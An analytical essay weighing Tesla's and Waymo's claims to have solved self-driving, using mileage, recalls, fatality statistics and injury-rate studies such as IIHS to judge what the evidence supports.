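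Mileage measures the size of a self-driving service, and a million more miles on the same streets are weak evidence of transfer. Tesla's fast-growing service passed one million unsupervised miles in early September 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by mid-October Tesla had driven 558,000 in a single week, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter. Lambert traces Musk's claim that the race "was never a real contest" to Austin, where Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in one week, more than Waymo's average of 406,000 there. Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average in one city.

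### School buses, dark traffic lights and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped correctly and then drove on too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release dated 20 August. The software has long included a feature that moves the car out of the way when it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and after that the system sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

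The citations came within about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving more than two million miles a week according to Boing Boing (2025), so there was less than one citation per million miles. A short test drive would almost certainly have missed the fault, and crash statistics could not have revealed it because there were no crashes. A software update introduced the fault, so good results for the July software could not have ruled it out in September.

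In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymos stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of requests caused delays. Remote help that works when one car in a thousand needs it can fail when all the cars in a district need it at once. Averages over ordinary days don't measure this risk, because using them to predict failures assumes that the failures are independent.

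The third gap involved water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed down but did not stop for a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather restrictions on its cars and changed their maps.

A critic can say that a general driver would not need a separate patch for each surprise. Waymo can answer that people also learn from specific warnings, and that a correction to its software soon reaches every car. Whether a patch makes the system more general depends on what it changes. Training the Go program KataGo against one trick, for example, left it open to slight variations of that trick. The bus fix should therefore be tested in other cases where a duty to wait conflicts with a duty to keep clear, such as when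 a crossing guard holds back traffic while an ambulance waits behind. If the car does better in those cases without special training, the patch has made it more general.

The interim flood remedy keeps cars away from dangerous water by shrinking the operating domain. This is sensible, but someone who needs a taxi in a storm may not get one. The remedy is not evidence that the car can handle more conditions than before.

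Over a longer period, the useful measure is the number of new kinds of failure per million miles, especially in new cities. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March (Quartz, 2026), before the flood incident happened. Serious new failures were therefore still appearing, and there are too few recalls to tell whether they are becoming rarer.

### How many miles without a death?

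In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109, by the rule of three). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove a car safe in this way before putting it on sale.

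Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and there were at least two fatal crashes in that period. If there had been no deaths, it would have been about one week's driving short of the target.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Waymo had stopped at a red light when the crash happened. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle and says that Waymo was not at fault. The crash report filed with NHTSA gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.
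- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle ran into the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, according to the report filed with NHTSA. Boing Boing describes the crash as fatal.

A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cut-off. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

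Waymo's own figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death up to June, so if that count is complete, no more than three were fatal. Each death raises the number of miles needed.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two deaths, Waymo's observed rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, but the upper limit is 2.3, about twice the human rate. To bring that limit down to the human rate, Waymo would need to drive 3.9 million miles a week for roughly another year and a half with no further deaths. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a firm conclusion, and it does not report deaths separately.

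The human rate includes deaths in which a blameless driver was hit. If we leave out both Waymo crashes because another vehicle ran into the Waymo or the Waymo was standing still, a fair comparison would have to leave out those deaths as well. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's total includes every fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit. The human rate would be higher if it were counted by vehicle, as Waymo's is, so the comparison would be more favourable to Waymo.

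The roads matter more than either adjustment. The figure of 1.09 covers motorways, country roads, snow and motorcycles, because Kalra and Paddock asked about cars that can drive everywhere. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of Waymo's miles, and the rest come from Austin and Atlanta. None of these places gets much snow. Even a billion clean miles there would come from the wrong distribution to support a claim about Minnesota in January. The 271 million miles also span six years of software, so no single version has driven close to that many.

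A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose that a car must have either half the human death rate or twice it. Over 271.3 million miles, the safer car would average about 1.5 deaths and the more dangerous one about 5.9. Exactly two deaths would be about five times as likely with the safer car. After seeing two deaths, someone who began with 50% confidence that the car was the safer kind should have 84%, and someone who began with 90% should have 98%.

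The starting figure therefore needs a justification. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This justifies some confidence, but Waymo ran the simulation, and the software was not tested on anything the simulation left out.

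### The evidence on injuries

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 271.3 million miles are enough to measure them. On Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Both differences are too large to be due to chance.

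Errors in the comparison could explain Waymo's lower injury-crash figure. The human figure of 1,024 includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the correction it would be about 696, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer. Empty cars may also distort the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which do not depend on having a passenger, also fell by 82%.

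The best outside check is the IIHS study of July 2026. IIHS removed duplicate reports and scrapes that an ordinary driver would never have reported, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. By city, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. IIHS judged the crashes independently but relied on Waymo's own count of its miles.

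In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. That remains true for deaths, but two analyses using different methods now agree that Waymo is safer on injuries in the places where it has driven most, so doubt about injuries there is much harder to sustain.

### Verdicts on the two claims

The evidence does not support Tesla's claim as written. In April 2026, Musk effectively admitted that the system was not yet ready for unsupervised driving everywhere when he listed the remaining obstacles. He also said cars with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer would never be capable of unsupervised driving, so any claim has to name the hardware as well as the software.

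Tesla announced in December 2026 that its taxis had driven ten million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether the total includes supervised miles. Even if all the miles were unsupervised and nobody died, by the rule of three the death rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Comparing injury rates requires far fewer miles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies did not publish their mileage. Tesla now publishes weekly figures, so a similar study of its taxis should become possible.

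Tesla's customers had driven nearly ten billion miles with its supervised self-driving system by April 2026. This is evidence of breadth, since no robotaxi service has covered a comparable range of roads. But those miles reflect the car and an alert driver working together, and the driver's corrections can hide the car's mistakes. To support the claim that self-driving is solved in general, Tesla would need to publish how often drivers had to prevent a crash, by region, road type and weather. The evidence does support the smaller claim that Tesla can start driverless service in several cities without detailed maps.

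Waymo's claim about injuries is well supported across the five metropolitan areas combined. The evidence does not yet cover deaths, motorways or its newer cities. Waymo has a generalised solution to this smaller problem if the standard is an average injury rate below that of human drivers. It does not if the car must also behave safely in every situation its service area presents, as the school buses and the flooded road show.

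Neither company has solved driving in general. Waymo's opening in Denver will be a useful test because Denver gets heavy snow and the cities in Waymo's published record do not. If Waymo suspends its service whenever it snows, its crash rate could stay excellent even if the cars never learned to drive in snow. A tester should count the trips that Waymo declines because of the weather, as well as the crashes on the trips it makes.
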